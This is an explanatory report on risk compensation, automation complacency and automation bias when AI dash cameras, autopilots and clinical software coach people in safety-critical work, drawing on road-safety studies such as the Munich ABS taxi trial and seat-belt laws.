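# Risk compensation when AI systems coach humans in safety-critical work

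## What are risk compensation and over-reliance, and what counts as AI coaching?

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel better protected. The idea comes mainly from road safety, where the economist Sam Peltzman made it famous in 1975. The usual example is a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster. Over-reliance is a separate problem, in which a person depends on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Both are relevant to a fairly new workplace use of artificial intelligence (AI), which now warns, scores, advises and monitors truck drivers, pilots and clinicians, whose mistakes can kill. If these people change their behaviour because they have this help, it may improve safety less than it should.

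A simple case is the AI cameras, made by Netradyne, that Amazon announced for its delivery vans in 2021. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Plans Cameras with AI in Its Delivery Vans* (2021), the cameras record all the time, warn the driver about problems such as speeding and distraction, and upload footage only after a trigger such as hard braking, drowsiness or following another vehicle too closely. When Amazon took the technology beyond the United States, it promised drivers "alerts and tips on safe driving".

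Suppose a driver in such a van hears a warning after following another vehicle too closely for several seconds. Even if the camera measures every gap correctly, the warning can fail in three ways. The driver may follow closer on purpose, counting on the alarm to sound in time, which is risk compensation. The driver may keep the same gap but watch the road less because the alarm has nearly always been right, which is automation complacency. Or the driver may learn what triggers the alarm and stay just short of it without driving any more safely, which is gaming the measure. A fleet manager will have trouble spotting gaming because the manager's records consist largely of the alarms.

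### Taking more risk and watching less

The broadest term is behavioural adaptation, which means any change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, whether it adds to the benefit or reduces it. A van driver who leaves longer gaps even when the camera is broken has adapted for the better. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, quote a narrower 1990 definition from the OECD, which covers only changes that the people who introduced the measure did not intend. That definition would exclude the longer gaps, because the alarm was meant to produce them.

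Risk compensation is one harmful form of adaptation, in which something that lowers danger induces behaviour that raises it. The term does not imply that this behaviour cancels all of the added safety. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of how near people stand to one another, distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's hypothesis that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and act to restore it. Homeostasis is one proposed explanation of risk compensation, and one can accept that compensation occurs without accepting that explanation.

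How much compensation matters depends on the offset, the share of a measure's expected safety benefit that disappears because people change their behaviour. Science Serving Society, the website of the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, sets out the starting point: the fractional reduction in harm that one would expect from a change if road users did not alter their behaviour. Call that expected reduction E and the reduction that actually follows A. Then

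offset = (E − A) / E.

If a device is expected to cut crashes by 20% but they fall by only 15%, the offset is 25%. At 100% no benefit is left, and above 100% the device has done harm. A negative offset means people's behaviour added to the benefit.

The formula suits airbags better than coaching. An airbag protects a driver whose habits stay the same, so E has a clear meaning. A following-distance alert works only if the driver responds to it, so its expected benefit with behaviour held fixed is zero. For coaching, E has to mean something like the benefit if drivers correct what the alert flags and change nothing else. Nobody observes that benefit directly. Comparing crash rates with and without the cameras gives only A, so a fleet could see fewer crashes and still be losing part of the benefit the cameras might have delivered.

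Over-reliance covers two more specific failures, one in monitoring and one in decisions. Parasuraman and Riley identified both as possible results of over-reliance, which they called "misuse", in a 1997 paper that supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing automation. The monitoring failure is automation complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. The decision failure is automation bias, which means following wrong machine advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call these two forms of automation bias errors of commission and errors of omission. They also argue that complacency and bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. A radiologist who barely looks at a scan because the software has marked nothing could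 be an example of either.

Deskilling is a slower effect, in which people who do a task with an aid lose the ability to do it without one. One Australian driver told Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios that his wife was annoyed with a loan car that had no reversing camera, because she could no longer reverse-park as she used to.

The examples below are invented, except for the parking case, but each is of a kind that people in the trade would recognise.

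| | Driving | Flying | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Follows closer because an alarm will sound | Passes nearer to a storm because the display shows where it is | Orders a stronger dose because the software will catch a dangerous one |
| Automation complacency | Looks at the road less while the car holds its lane | Stops cross-checking altitude while the autopilot holds it | Skims scans that the software usually reads correctly |
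| Automation bias | Changes lane because the blind-spot light is dark | Acts on a false engine warning without checking the gauges | Overlooks a fracture that the software did not mark |
| Deskilling | Cannot reverse-park without the camera | Flies a rough manual approach after years of autopilot | Reads scans worse without the software than before it came |
| Gaming the measure | Drops back just before the alarm would sound | Keeps the descent rate just inside the limit that triggers a report | Enters a stock reason to close an alert |

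In risk compensation, a driver knowingly accepts a short gap because the alarm seems to make it safer. Complacency is an unchosen lapse in watching, and a complacent driver, if asked, might sincerely describe a normal, careful day at work. An employer can address risk compensation by changing what the driver gains or loses from the choice, or by correcting an inflated idea of what the alarm can do. Penalties and bonuses do less for a lapse that the driver has not noticed, so remedies for complacency have to keep the driver's eyes on the road or bring them back. Deskilling calls for practice without the aid, and gaming calls for a better measure.

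In principle, researchers can use the data to distinguish compensation, which is a choice, from complacency, which is a lapse. Compensation should show up as shorter gaps with the driver's eyes still on the road, and complacency as longer glances away and later braking at an unchanged gap. In practice the two overlap, since a driver who texts because "the camera will warn me" has chosen to stop watching. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* describes a similar case in medicine, involving patients rather than clinicians. If people know that an internet company screens their searches for signs of disease, some may put off seeing a doctor because they assume they would have been alerted. The article calls this risk compensation, but it is just as much an error of omission, since the patient takes the absence of an alert as a clean result.

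Any of these can result from misunderstanding the system. Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues (2016), in *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, note that some systems reach their limits so rarely that drivers have little chance to notice and understand those limits.

### From video to a coaching session

AI dash cameras are a form of telematics, which uses sensors, cameras or a phone to record and send data about how someone drives. One lens faces the road and, in many models, another faces the driver. Image recognition lets the camera detect things that a speed or braking sensor cannot. Examples listed by Samsara, an American fleet-technology company, include tailgating, lane departure, phone use, eating, drowsiness, a missing seat belt and failure to stop at a railway crossing.

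Samsara's help pages describe how its camera software monitors following distance. The software estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and uses the current speed to convert it to a gap in seconds. By default, Samsara counts an event when the vehicle is travelling faster than 35 mph and the gap stays under 1.0 second for at least 15 seconds. At 55 mph, a one-second gap is about 25 metres. A fleet can set the gap threshold anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and can lengthen the required duration to 30 or 60 seconds. By default, the event goes to the manager's inbox with footage from shortly before and after, and the driver hears nothing because the audible alert in the cab is off unless the fleet turns it on.

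These settings would also make the system easy to game. A van that follows 0.8 seconds behind a car for twelve seconds, drops back and then closes up again triggers no event. Nor does any gap, however short, at speeds below 35 mph, which covers driving on most residential streets.

Many fleets warn drivers before reporting them to a manager. Samsara's *In-Cab Nudges (Alerts)* describes audible prompts that repeat until the driver corrects the behaviour or reaches a set number of prompts within twelve hours or a single trip. The event goes to the manager and counts towards the driver's score only if the driver reaches that limit. "They get so many nudges before it lets the company know," the president of one trucking company said in Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching*, a 2026 trade report. This grace period spares drivers a reprimand for a single slip, but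 it also lets them learn how many prompts they can ignore before the system reports them.

Samsara turns these events into a score by starting each driver at 100 and subtracting points for each type of behaviour. For most behaviours, the deduction is the number of events times a weight set by the fleet, divided by thousands of miles driven. With an invented weight of 2, three harsh-braking events in 1,500 miles would deduct 3 × 2 / 1.5 = 4 points. Tailgating is scored against driving time instead of distance, and speeding by the share of driving time spent over the limit. Motive, a rival supplier, also subtracts weighted events from 100. These scores reflect the behaviours each fleet sets the camera to detect and the thresholds and weights it chooses, and they don't measure crash risk directly.

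A person usually becomes involved at the end. The manager can share an event with the driver for self-review or send it to a coaching session. In the procedure Samsara describes, a coach goes through the flagged behaviour, the video and any notes with the driver, and both may sign a summary. A later report tracks how often the coached behaviour recurs. Software is now taking over some of this work. Transport Topics describes weekly recap videos in which an AI avatar reviews a driver's performance, and an AI voice agent that phones a drowsy driver and asks them to pull over. It also describes a Motive tool that assigns each event a confidence score, so that staff review the doubtful ones before a manager sees them.

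Samsara advises employers never to base decisions about pay, routes or dismissal on the score alone, and warns drivers that the technology is no substitute for attentive driving. Under this advice, employers can still count the score towards pay, which gives drivers enough reason to care about their scores.

### Which systems are coaching

In the strict sense, AI coaching is AI output meant to change how a person works. It can be given live, after the event, or as a score. The dash camera fits this definition. Many related systems use the same sensors or software for other purposes, so it helps to sort them by what they do.

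| What the system does | Example | Coaching in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the event | Safety score, weekly recap, manager's session | Yes |
| Live warning | Spoken alert about phone use or a short gap | Yes, if it concerns the person's own conduct |
| Monitoring of attention | Reminder to look at the road | Yes, for one habit only |
| Review of a person's work | Software that rereads a scan after the radiologist | Only if the findings go back to the radiologist as feedback |
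| Advice on a decision | Warning that two drugs interact | No |
| Shared control | Car that steers and keeps its distance | No |

Live warnings are a borderline case of coaching. A forward collision warning is meant to make the driver brake immediately, and it works if the van stops. The following-distance alert from the same camera is meant to change a habit, so it has failed if the driver needs it just as often the next month.

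Advice on a decision mostly means clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. It is designed to influence the next prescription or diagnosis, and any lasting effect on the clinician is a by-product.

A driver monitoring system uses gaze, head position or steering input to infer whether the driver is paying attention, and issues reminders if not. *Trust but Verify*, from the American motoring organisation AAA, describes a version with a camera on the driver's face and one that tracks steering wheel movements. In private cars, these systems are largely meant to keep drivers watching while the car does some of the driving. In work vehicles, they also monitor ordinary manual driving. By default, Samsara's camera registers inattention after nine seconds at speeds above 25 mph.

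In shared control, the system takes over part of the task itself. Its main form on the road is partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. The standards body SAE calls this Level 2 on its scale from 0 to 5. According to SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a person who neglects the road with adaptive cruise control engaged "still has the role of driver".

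### Crash avoidance and convenience

The label "advanced driver assistance systems" (ADAS) covers two groups of car features that have little in common for this report's purposes. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) separates them by what they are designed to do. Crash-avoidance features warn of a hazard, intervene in an emergency or help the driver see at night. Convenience features relieve the stress or boredom of driving. They include adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and distance, and lane centring, which steers continuously. Partial automation (Level 2) combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The Volvo owner's manual cited in the paper describes the company's version as a way to make long motorway trips more relaxed, and SAE's magazine, SAE Update (2022), reports that carmakers advertise Level 2 more often as a convenience feature than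 as a safety feature.

SAE makes nearly the same division on different grounds. Its levels of automation apply only to systems that perform some of the driving on a sustained basis. They exclude systems that only warn, as well as automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, which act for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. Systems with similar names can be classified differently. SAE treats lane keeping assistance, which nudges a drifting car back, as a momentary aid, but lane centring as driving automation.

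Drivers tend to adapt to the two groups in different ways. Emergency braking may go unnoticed for years, and a driver who never feels it work has little to compensate for and no task to stop doing. Drivers notice lane centring on every motorway trip, and it immediately frees up their attention. A finding about one group is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a claim that "ADAS" does or doesn't make drivers careless usually needs to specify which feature the car had.

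### Borrowing evidence from other systems

Few studies directly test whether AI coaching leads people to take more risks or pay less attention. Most of the relevant evidence comes from partial automation, autopilots, clinical software and older safety devices. This evidence is informative because those settings also involve people doing dangerous work alongside a system they know catches many errors.

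Evidence from other aids is more useful for judging whether coaching has an effect than for judging how large the effect is. A car that steers itself takes over part of the driving, while a dash camera leaves all of it to the driver, so there is probably less room for complacency. Coaching at work also differs from most of the other aids because somebody may see the result. A motorist with a collision warning in a private car can follow closely without explaining it to anyone, but a coached van driver who does the same may lose points and have to watch the video with a manager. That pressure discourages risk compensation but also gives drivers a reason to game the system, so studies of private motorists could easily overstate risk compensation and miss gaming altogether.

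## When do safety aids lead people to take more risk?

Economists treat risk compensation as an ordinary trade-off. Driving faster, for example, saves time but adds danger. An aid that makes every speed safer reduces that added danger, so a driver who cares about both time and safety will probably use the aid to gain a little of each. Swedish drivers did this with studded winter tyres in the 1970s. Leonard Evans, in a 1991 chapter on Science Serving Society, describes a study in which cars with studs took a curve faster than cars on ordinary tyres, but not fast enough to use up the extra grip. The studs still made a skid less likely, but by less than if drivers had not sped up.

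### A model of speed choice

Evans traces the mathematical version of this argument to a 1977 paper by O'Neill, in which the driver chooses only a speed. Suppose that travel time per kilometre is proportional to 1/v, where v is speed, and that the risk of a fatal crash per kilometre is proportional to v⁴, a common rule of thumb in road safety. The driver then wants to minimise

C(v) = a/v + b·v⁴,

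where a stands for how much the driver values time, and b for how dangerous the road and vehicle are and how much the driver minds the danger. At the best speed, the time saved by going slightly faster is worth exactly the added risk. That happens when a/v² = 4b·v³, or

v⁵ = a/(4b).

An aid that cuts risk by 30% at every speed changes b to 0.7b. The best speed rises by a factor of 0.7^(−1/5), or about 1.07. A driver who used to drive at 100 km/h now drives at 107 and saves about four minutes on a journey that took an hour. The higher speed by itself raises the risk by a third, so the driver ends up with 0.7 × 1.33 = 0.93 of the original risk. Risk falls by about 7% instead of 30%, so the higher speed offsets about 77% of the aid's safety benefit.

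This assumes the driver knows exactly how much the aid reduces risk. Drivers choose their speed based on how much they think the aid reduces risk, but crashes depend on the actual reduction. In the table, the actual reduction stays at 30% while the driver's estimate varies.

| Cut in risk the driver believes in | Change in speed | Change in actual risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −30% | 0% |
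| 5% | +1% | −27% | 10% |
| 30% | +7% | −7% | 77% |
| 50% | +15% | +22% | 173% |

A driver who barely notices the aid keeps nine-tenths of its benefit, but one who thinks it halves the risk would be safer without it. Painted pedestrian crossings may be a real example of an aid that makes people less safe because they trust it too much. Evans cites a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings. Relative to the number of people crossing, vehicles hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted ones. He suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer, while approaching drivers became no more careful, or not careful enough to justify that feeling.

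The figures depend on the assumed risk curve. If risk rose with the square of speed, the offset for a well-informed driver would be 63% instead of 77%. The model also covers only the driver. If the aid protects only people inside the vehicle, a pedestrian faces a faster vehicle without that protection, and in the example the pedestrian's risk rises by a third.

Evans doubts that people drive like this. He mentions a survey in Kuwait one August in which 30% of car occupants were driving around just to keep cool in their air-conditioned cars, so they had no reason to save time. The model is more plausible for someone with deliveries to finish, but even that driver may use the added safety in other ways, such as setting out in worse weather or watching the road less.

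### When an aid makes people more careful

The same equation predicts that drivers will take more care when an aid reveals a danger they had underestimated. For example, if a driver thinks a road is half as dangerous as it is and a warning corrects that belief, the driver's best speed falls by 13% and the risk by 43%, with no change to the vehicle or the road.

Professional drivers seem to respond to danger when they notice it. In one experiment that Evans cites, twelve army drivers followed another truck for eleven hours a day on four consecutive days, and they left longer gaps as they grew tired. A drowsiness alert might prompt the same response in a driver who hasn't yet noticed they are tired.

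An aid can also make care more effective. Suppose one bend in a hundred is icy and the driver can't tell which. Slowing down for all of them takes several minutes and achieves nothing at ninety-nine, so many drivers won't bother. A warning at the icy bend lets them slow down only there, which takes little time. But a driver who used to be slightly cautious everywhere may now go faster at the other ninety-nine, because the system gives no warning there. The net effect depends on how careful the driver was before and how often the system misses ice.

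Drivers may also use information in ways its designers did not intend. Traffic lights in Israel blinked green for two or three seconds before turning yellow, to help drivers stop in time. Crashes increased, according to before-and-after comparisons that Evans reviews. He suspects that some drivers used the extra notice to get through the junction.

### Peltzman, Wilde and the claim of a full offset

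Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled the whole benefit of the American car safety rules of the 1960s. These rules had brought in seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other protection. Vrolix (2006) describes his method in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Using accident data from 1947 to 1972, Peltzman estimated how deaths had varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and other factors before regulation, and projected those patterns forward. Deaths under regulation were no lower than projected, and he concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that crashes involving only property damage had increased,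 as one would expect if better-protected drivers were driving more aggressively.

If the projected number of deaths without regulation is too low, this design will make a law that saves lives look useless. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, reanalysed the data, found numerous errors and showed that the model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules existed. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. Vrolix reports that they found signs of added danger to pedestrians and cyclists, but far too little to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

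A more direct approach is to compare cars built under the rules with cars built before them while both are on the road. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) did this with records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, it found that the regulated cars had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile, and it estimated that the regulations had saved about 37,000 lives in total. The regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation predicts more. These results contradict Peltzman's estimate of a 100% offset, but they don't rule out that drivers compensate, because his theory does not fix the size of the offset.

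Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, published in 1982, predicts that people compensate fully for safety aids. According to the theory, drivers always return to their preferred level of perceived risk, or target, so they respond to better brakes by speeding up until they feel no safer than before. A population's long-run accident rate therefore depends only on its target, and only measures that change the target are useful. Wilde proposed rewarding safe behaviour and crash-free records and punishing unsafe behaviour and crashes.

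His best-known evidence is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Vrolix reports that deaths and injuries dropped sharply at once, then returned to their previous level within about a year. This is good evidence that people take more care when they feel in danger. But the speed-choice model predicts the same pattern without any fixed target, because drivers should slow down when they think the road has become more dangerous and speed up again when they learn it hasn't.

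Most researchers reject the full offset because risks that should be equal under the theory differ greatly. Evans notes that deaths per mile on some American rural roads were more than nine times those on urban motorways, and that the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times that of 1988. Wilde's target concerns risk per hour, not per mile, but no plausible conversion would close gaps that large. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure a driver's target, so it is easy to explain away a contrary result by saying the target moved.

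### Anti-lock brakes in taxis and private cars

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Drivers can feel what ABS does, so it ought to encourage risk compensation. To test Wilde's theory, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986, as they report in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*.

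A separate analysis of past German crashes had predicted that ABS would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In the trial, the taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference could have been due to chance. Vrolix reports that the drivers with ABS went faster, turned more sharply, held their lane less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. They also braked very hard more often. In a further year of records, they had more accidents on slippery roads, where ABS should help most.

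Drivers appear to have offset the entire benefit. This estimate is rough because the prediction concerned severe crashes in general traffic, while the trial counted all accidents involving city taxis. A result of "no significant difference" is also compatible with a modest improvement. Evans notes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were milder than the ones it prevented, so total harm may have fallen even though the number of crashes did not. The trial is still strong evidence of compensation, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the more reckless drivers got the better brakes.

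A study of taxi drivers travelling between Oslo and its airport found a similar pattern. Drivers with ABS followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average and those without it by 2.8 seconds, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. This is weaker evidence because ABS was not randomly assigned.

American researchers did not find the same effect in private cars. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent instrumented cars to twelve long-distance commuters for two months, with ABS working for one month and disabled for the other. The researchers told the drivers only that the study was testing equipment for recording normal driving. Speed, following distance, braking and lane changes were much the same in both months. The measurements did show differences between younger and older drivers, so they were sensitive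 enough to detect some differences in driving style.

Still, a study of only twelve people could easily miss a 3% rise in speed, which adds about 13% to the risk of death under the fourth-power rule. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also used a laser gun and number plates to compare the speeds of passing cars with and without ABS in Ohio. Cars with ABS were slightly faster at each site, but the differences were not statistically significant.

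Drivers' knowledge of their brakes could explain much of the disagreement. Mazzae and colleagues describe a test-track experiment in which people who had heard an explanation of ABS drove faster than people with ordinary brakes. The experimenters attributed this more to knowing about the system than to practising with it. But in a national telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS. A Munich taxi driver who braked hundreds of times a shift was in a much better position to learn what the brakes could do and take advantage of it.

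### Seat belts

Seat belts reduce injury in a crash without changing how the car handles, and drivers seem to compensate for them much less. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, use rose from 16% to 77%. Researchers measured speeds, following distances and behaviour at junctions before and after the law, and did the same in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways.

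Death rates point to a similar conclusion. Evans compared the falls in deaths that followed belt laws with those expected from the rise in belt use, and put the offset between 10% and −20%, where a negative figure means that drivers became more careful. If belts did make drivers a little more careful, it may be because buckling up reminds them that they might crash. In a large American study published in 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no evidence that wearing belts more often changed how people drove.

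Other studies disagree, mostly because they found more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. William Evans and John Graham analysed deaths in the fifty American states from 1975 to 1987. Vrolix reports that they found belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%, but that pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3% in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else. Similar rises followed Britain's 1983 belt law. These studies counted deaths but did not observe driving, so they can't show whether drivers became more aggressive or something else changed, such as the amount of cycling. The Newfoundland observations of driving offer little evidence that belted drivers became more aggressive.

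A minority of people may compensate. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, by a researcher who had earlier tested seat belts on go-kart drivers, describes a Dutch follow-up on real roads with people who habitually refused to wear belts. When they buckled up at the experimenter's request, they drove faster, followed more closely and braked later. If only some people react this way, an average over all drivers can hide the effect. *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) raises this problem about the field in general.

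Evans argues that drivers respond differently to belts and brakes because they feel better brakes at every stop, whereas a fatal crash is so unlikely on any one trip that they hardly think about their improved chance of surviving it. For the same reason, he thinks a possible $20 fine does more to control speed than the risk of being killed. A coaching system that takes points off a score every week is more like the fine than the seat belt.

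### Ruling out other explanations

A safety device can reduce crashes less than expected without anyone taking more risk. The device may work badly, people may use it incorrectly, or riskier people may be more likely to choose it. NHTSA investigated several such explanations for antilock brakes after early studies linked them to fewer collisions between vehicles on wet roads but more cars running off the road.

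Mazzae and colleagues summarise tests of nine car models in eighteen stopping situations. ABS shortened most stops, though it lengthened them by 27% on loose gravel, so poor brakes were not to blame. Improper use seemed a more likely explanation. When experimenters suddenly pushed a foam car into drivers' path on a dry track, only 32% of the drivers pressed the pedal hard enough to activate ABS. On a wet track 97% did, and there ABS clearly reduced crashes. Crash statistics alone can't show whether drivers never got the benefit of ABS or got it and then offset it by driving faster. The programme found no single cause, and by 2000 the crash records of newer cars looked considerably better.

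Selection is harder to rule out when people buy the device themselves. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) examined live warnings, so their study is some of the closest evidence to AI coaching. They matched every speeding ticket that Israeli police issued in 2018 to records of 2.6 million cars. Models that warned of lane departure, a short gap or a nearby pedestrian had roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets than comparable models without the warning. The alerts may have encouraged speeding, but people who like to drive fast may also prefer newer, better-equipped cars. The researchers also used parking tickets to estimate how readily each model's drivers broke rules, and found the link with speeding only among models whose drivers broke them often. Risk compensation by a reckless minority could explain this pattern,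 but selection could explain it equally well.

A good study assigns the aid at random, or switches it on and off for the same drivers, and records how they drive as well as whether they crash. If drivers compensate, they should drive faster or follow more closely in ordinary driving, but only after they learn what the aid does. If the aid is weak, neither their driving nor their crash rate changes. If drivers aren't using the aid, researchers can see that in the logs. If riskier drivers chose the aid, they will have been driving differently before they got it.

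To test whether an AI coach leads drivers to take more risk, a fleet could install cameras in every cab, record without alerts for a month, and then turn on the alerts for a random half of the drivers. It could also vary what it tells drivers about the system. If drivers who are told that the collision warning is highly reliable follow more closely than drivers who have the same equipment but are told about its limits, the difference comes from what they believe about it.

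### Hedlund's conditions and the AI coach

In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund reduced the evidence to four conditions. People are likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects them, if they have a reason to change their behaviour and if they are free to do so. He wasn't writing about AI coaches, but the conditions give a fair idea of when to expect people to compensate for them.

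Drivers will certainly notice a coach that talks to them, but it is less clear whether they will take more risk because of it. The coach doesn't improve their brakes or tyres, so it can only make them feel safer. A collision warning meant to catch mistakes in time is much more likely to do that than a weekly score, which mainly shows drivers that someone is watching. When such warnings were still largely experimental, Lund and O'Neill (1994) predicted in *IVHS* that drivers would offset some of the safety benefit of any system that helps them detect emergencies by taking more risk. Drivers also have more reason to go faster when they are behind schedule than when they are paid by the hour.

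Coached drivers are less free than private motorists to change how they drive, because tailgating lowers their scores. But a manager controls only what the camera scores, so any compensation will probably appear in behavior it doesn't score. Lund and O'Neill note that one in seven American drivers with ABS said in a survey that they had driven in weather they would have avoided without it. A score based on following distance and phone use would miss that decision, so a fleet that tracked only scores could wrongly conclude that coaching had completely succeeded.

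Working towards a safety target can also make people more careful in ways that nobody is scoring. An article from COSSA (2023), an American association of social-science organisations, describes two groups of delivery drivers who met a safety target. Only the group that had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. A fleet might therefore benefit more from a coach if its drivers help decide what they are coached on.

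## Why do people watch less closely when a machine is usually right?

Checking a machine's work catches something only when the machine is wrong. Suppose a van driver's mirror checks used to catch ten hazards a month, and a new camera would catch seven of those anyway. The checks now catch only three hazards that the camera would miss, but they take as much effort as before, and the driver also needs attention to find addresses. The driver will tend to look less often, perhaps without deciding to, and so use some of the added safety to free attention for other things, much as drivers in the speed-choice model use some of it to save time.

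Rarity adds to the problem, because people often miss things they seldom find, even when looking for them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes it as a difficulty in baggage screening and in mammography, where only three to five cases in a thousand are cancers. When a machine deals with most faults, those left for the person to find are even rarer.

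Watching for something that rarely happens is also tiring. People tend to get worse at detecting it the longer they watch, a pattern known as the vigilance decrement, and they report stress and a high workload even though they seem to be doing very little.

People may also try less hard when someone else is doing the same job, an effect called social loafing. In the classic example, people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether a robot has the same effect. They asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot arm had apparently inspected the boards and marked what it found. The robot's marks were perfect for three rounds, but in the fourth it missed five defects. Students checking after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with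 4.2 for students working alone.

The pictures were blurred except for a small window that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers knew where each student had looked. Both groups uncovered nearly all of every board and took their time. The students working with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without registering them, and a supervisor who checked only whether they had looked would have seen nothing wrong. The experiment can't show whether they felt less responsible or expected the robot to be right.

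### The reliability experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's failures. An earlier report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the method. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulator, where they had to keep a target centred with a joystick, move fuel between tanks and watch four gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. A computer fixed most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each one it missed.

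For some participants, the computer fixed the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. Both groups therefore had the same average number of missed faults to find. The experimenters told everyone that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The two groups did about equally well in the first block and then diverged. After the fourth block, participants with the alternating computer were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. For those with the constant computer, the detection rate stayed low throughout the 100 minutes it was running. When the experimenters switched the computer off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

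When the computer's performance stayed constant, whether it fixed 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference to how closely people watched it. This evidence suggests that people stop checking a machine because its performance never changes, even if that performance isn't especially good. The researchers had predicted this from the idea that people form an early opinion of a device and stop revising it if nothing prompts them to. But the experiment split only 24 people between four schedules, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

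Parasuraman and colleagues found this complacency only when participants had other tasks to do. Participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. This fits the idea that people shift their attention to tasks where it is more useful, and it suggests that complacency is a greater risk for a driver in city traffic than for someone whose only job is to monitor the machine.

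### Sensible economy or error?

Checking less is often reasonable. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses radiologists using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If unmarked areas rarely contain cancer and time is short, spending less time on them makes good use of the software. The paper also reports two objections to the word "complacency". Moray argued that using it blames operators for problems that often lie in the tool, and Wickens and Dixon argued that operators know the aid is imperfect but depend on it to save effort for other work.

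A simple rule shows when this is justified. Suppose a check would catch a hazard with probability p if there were no machine, the machine misses a share m of such hazards, and a missed hazard costs L. The check is then worth making if

m × p × L > k,

where k is the cost of the check in time and effort. A lower m makes fewer checks worthwhile. Watching less becomes over-reliance when the person thinks m is lower than it is, and experience is a slow way to find out. A driver who has seen a camera catch a hundred hazards in a row can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 3%. The rule can also give a different answer for the person checking than for everyone else, since a tired radiologist bears all of k but the patient bears most of L.

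In the simulator experiment, the constant group was no better at steering or managing fuel, which suggests that they weren't moving their attention to better uses. Cymek describes a similar result from a simulated chemical plant, where people who checked after a highly reliable colleague verified much less but put no more effort into the task that was theirs alone. They may have saved themselves some effort, which has value, but nobody else benefited.

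### Experts and teams

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The claim about training is strong, given that participants in the simulator experiment became good at catching failures when the computer's reliability varied.

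Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that prompting software helped less skilled mammogram readers with easier cancers but hindered the most skilled readers with difficult ones. An average over all readers would hide this difference. Trials that plant errors in the advice given to physicians test experts more directly.

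Adding a second person does not always improve monitoring. Cymek reviews two aviation studies in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals. In one chemical-plant study, people working in pairs checked so much less that together they covered no more than one person alone.

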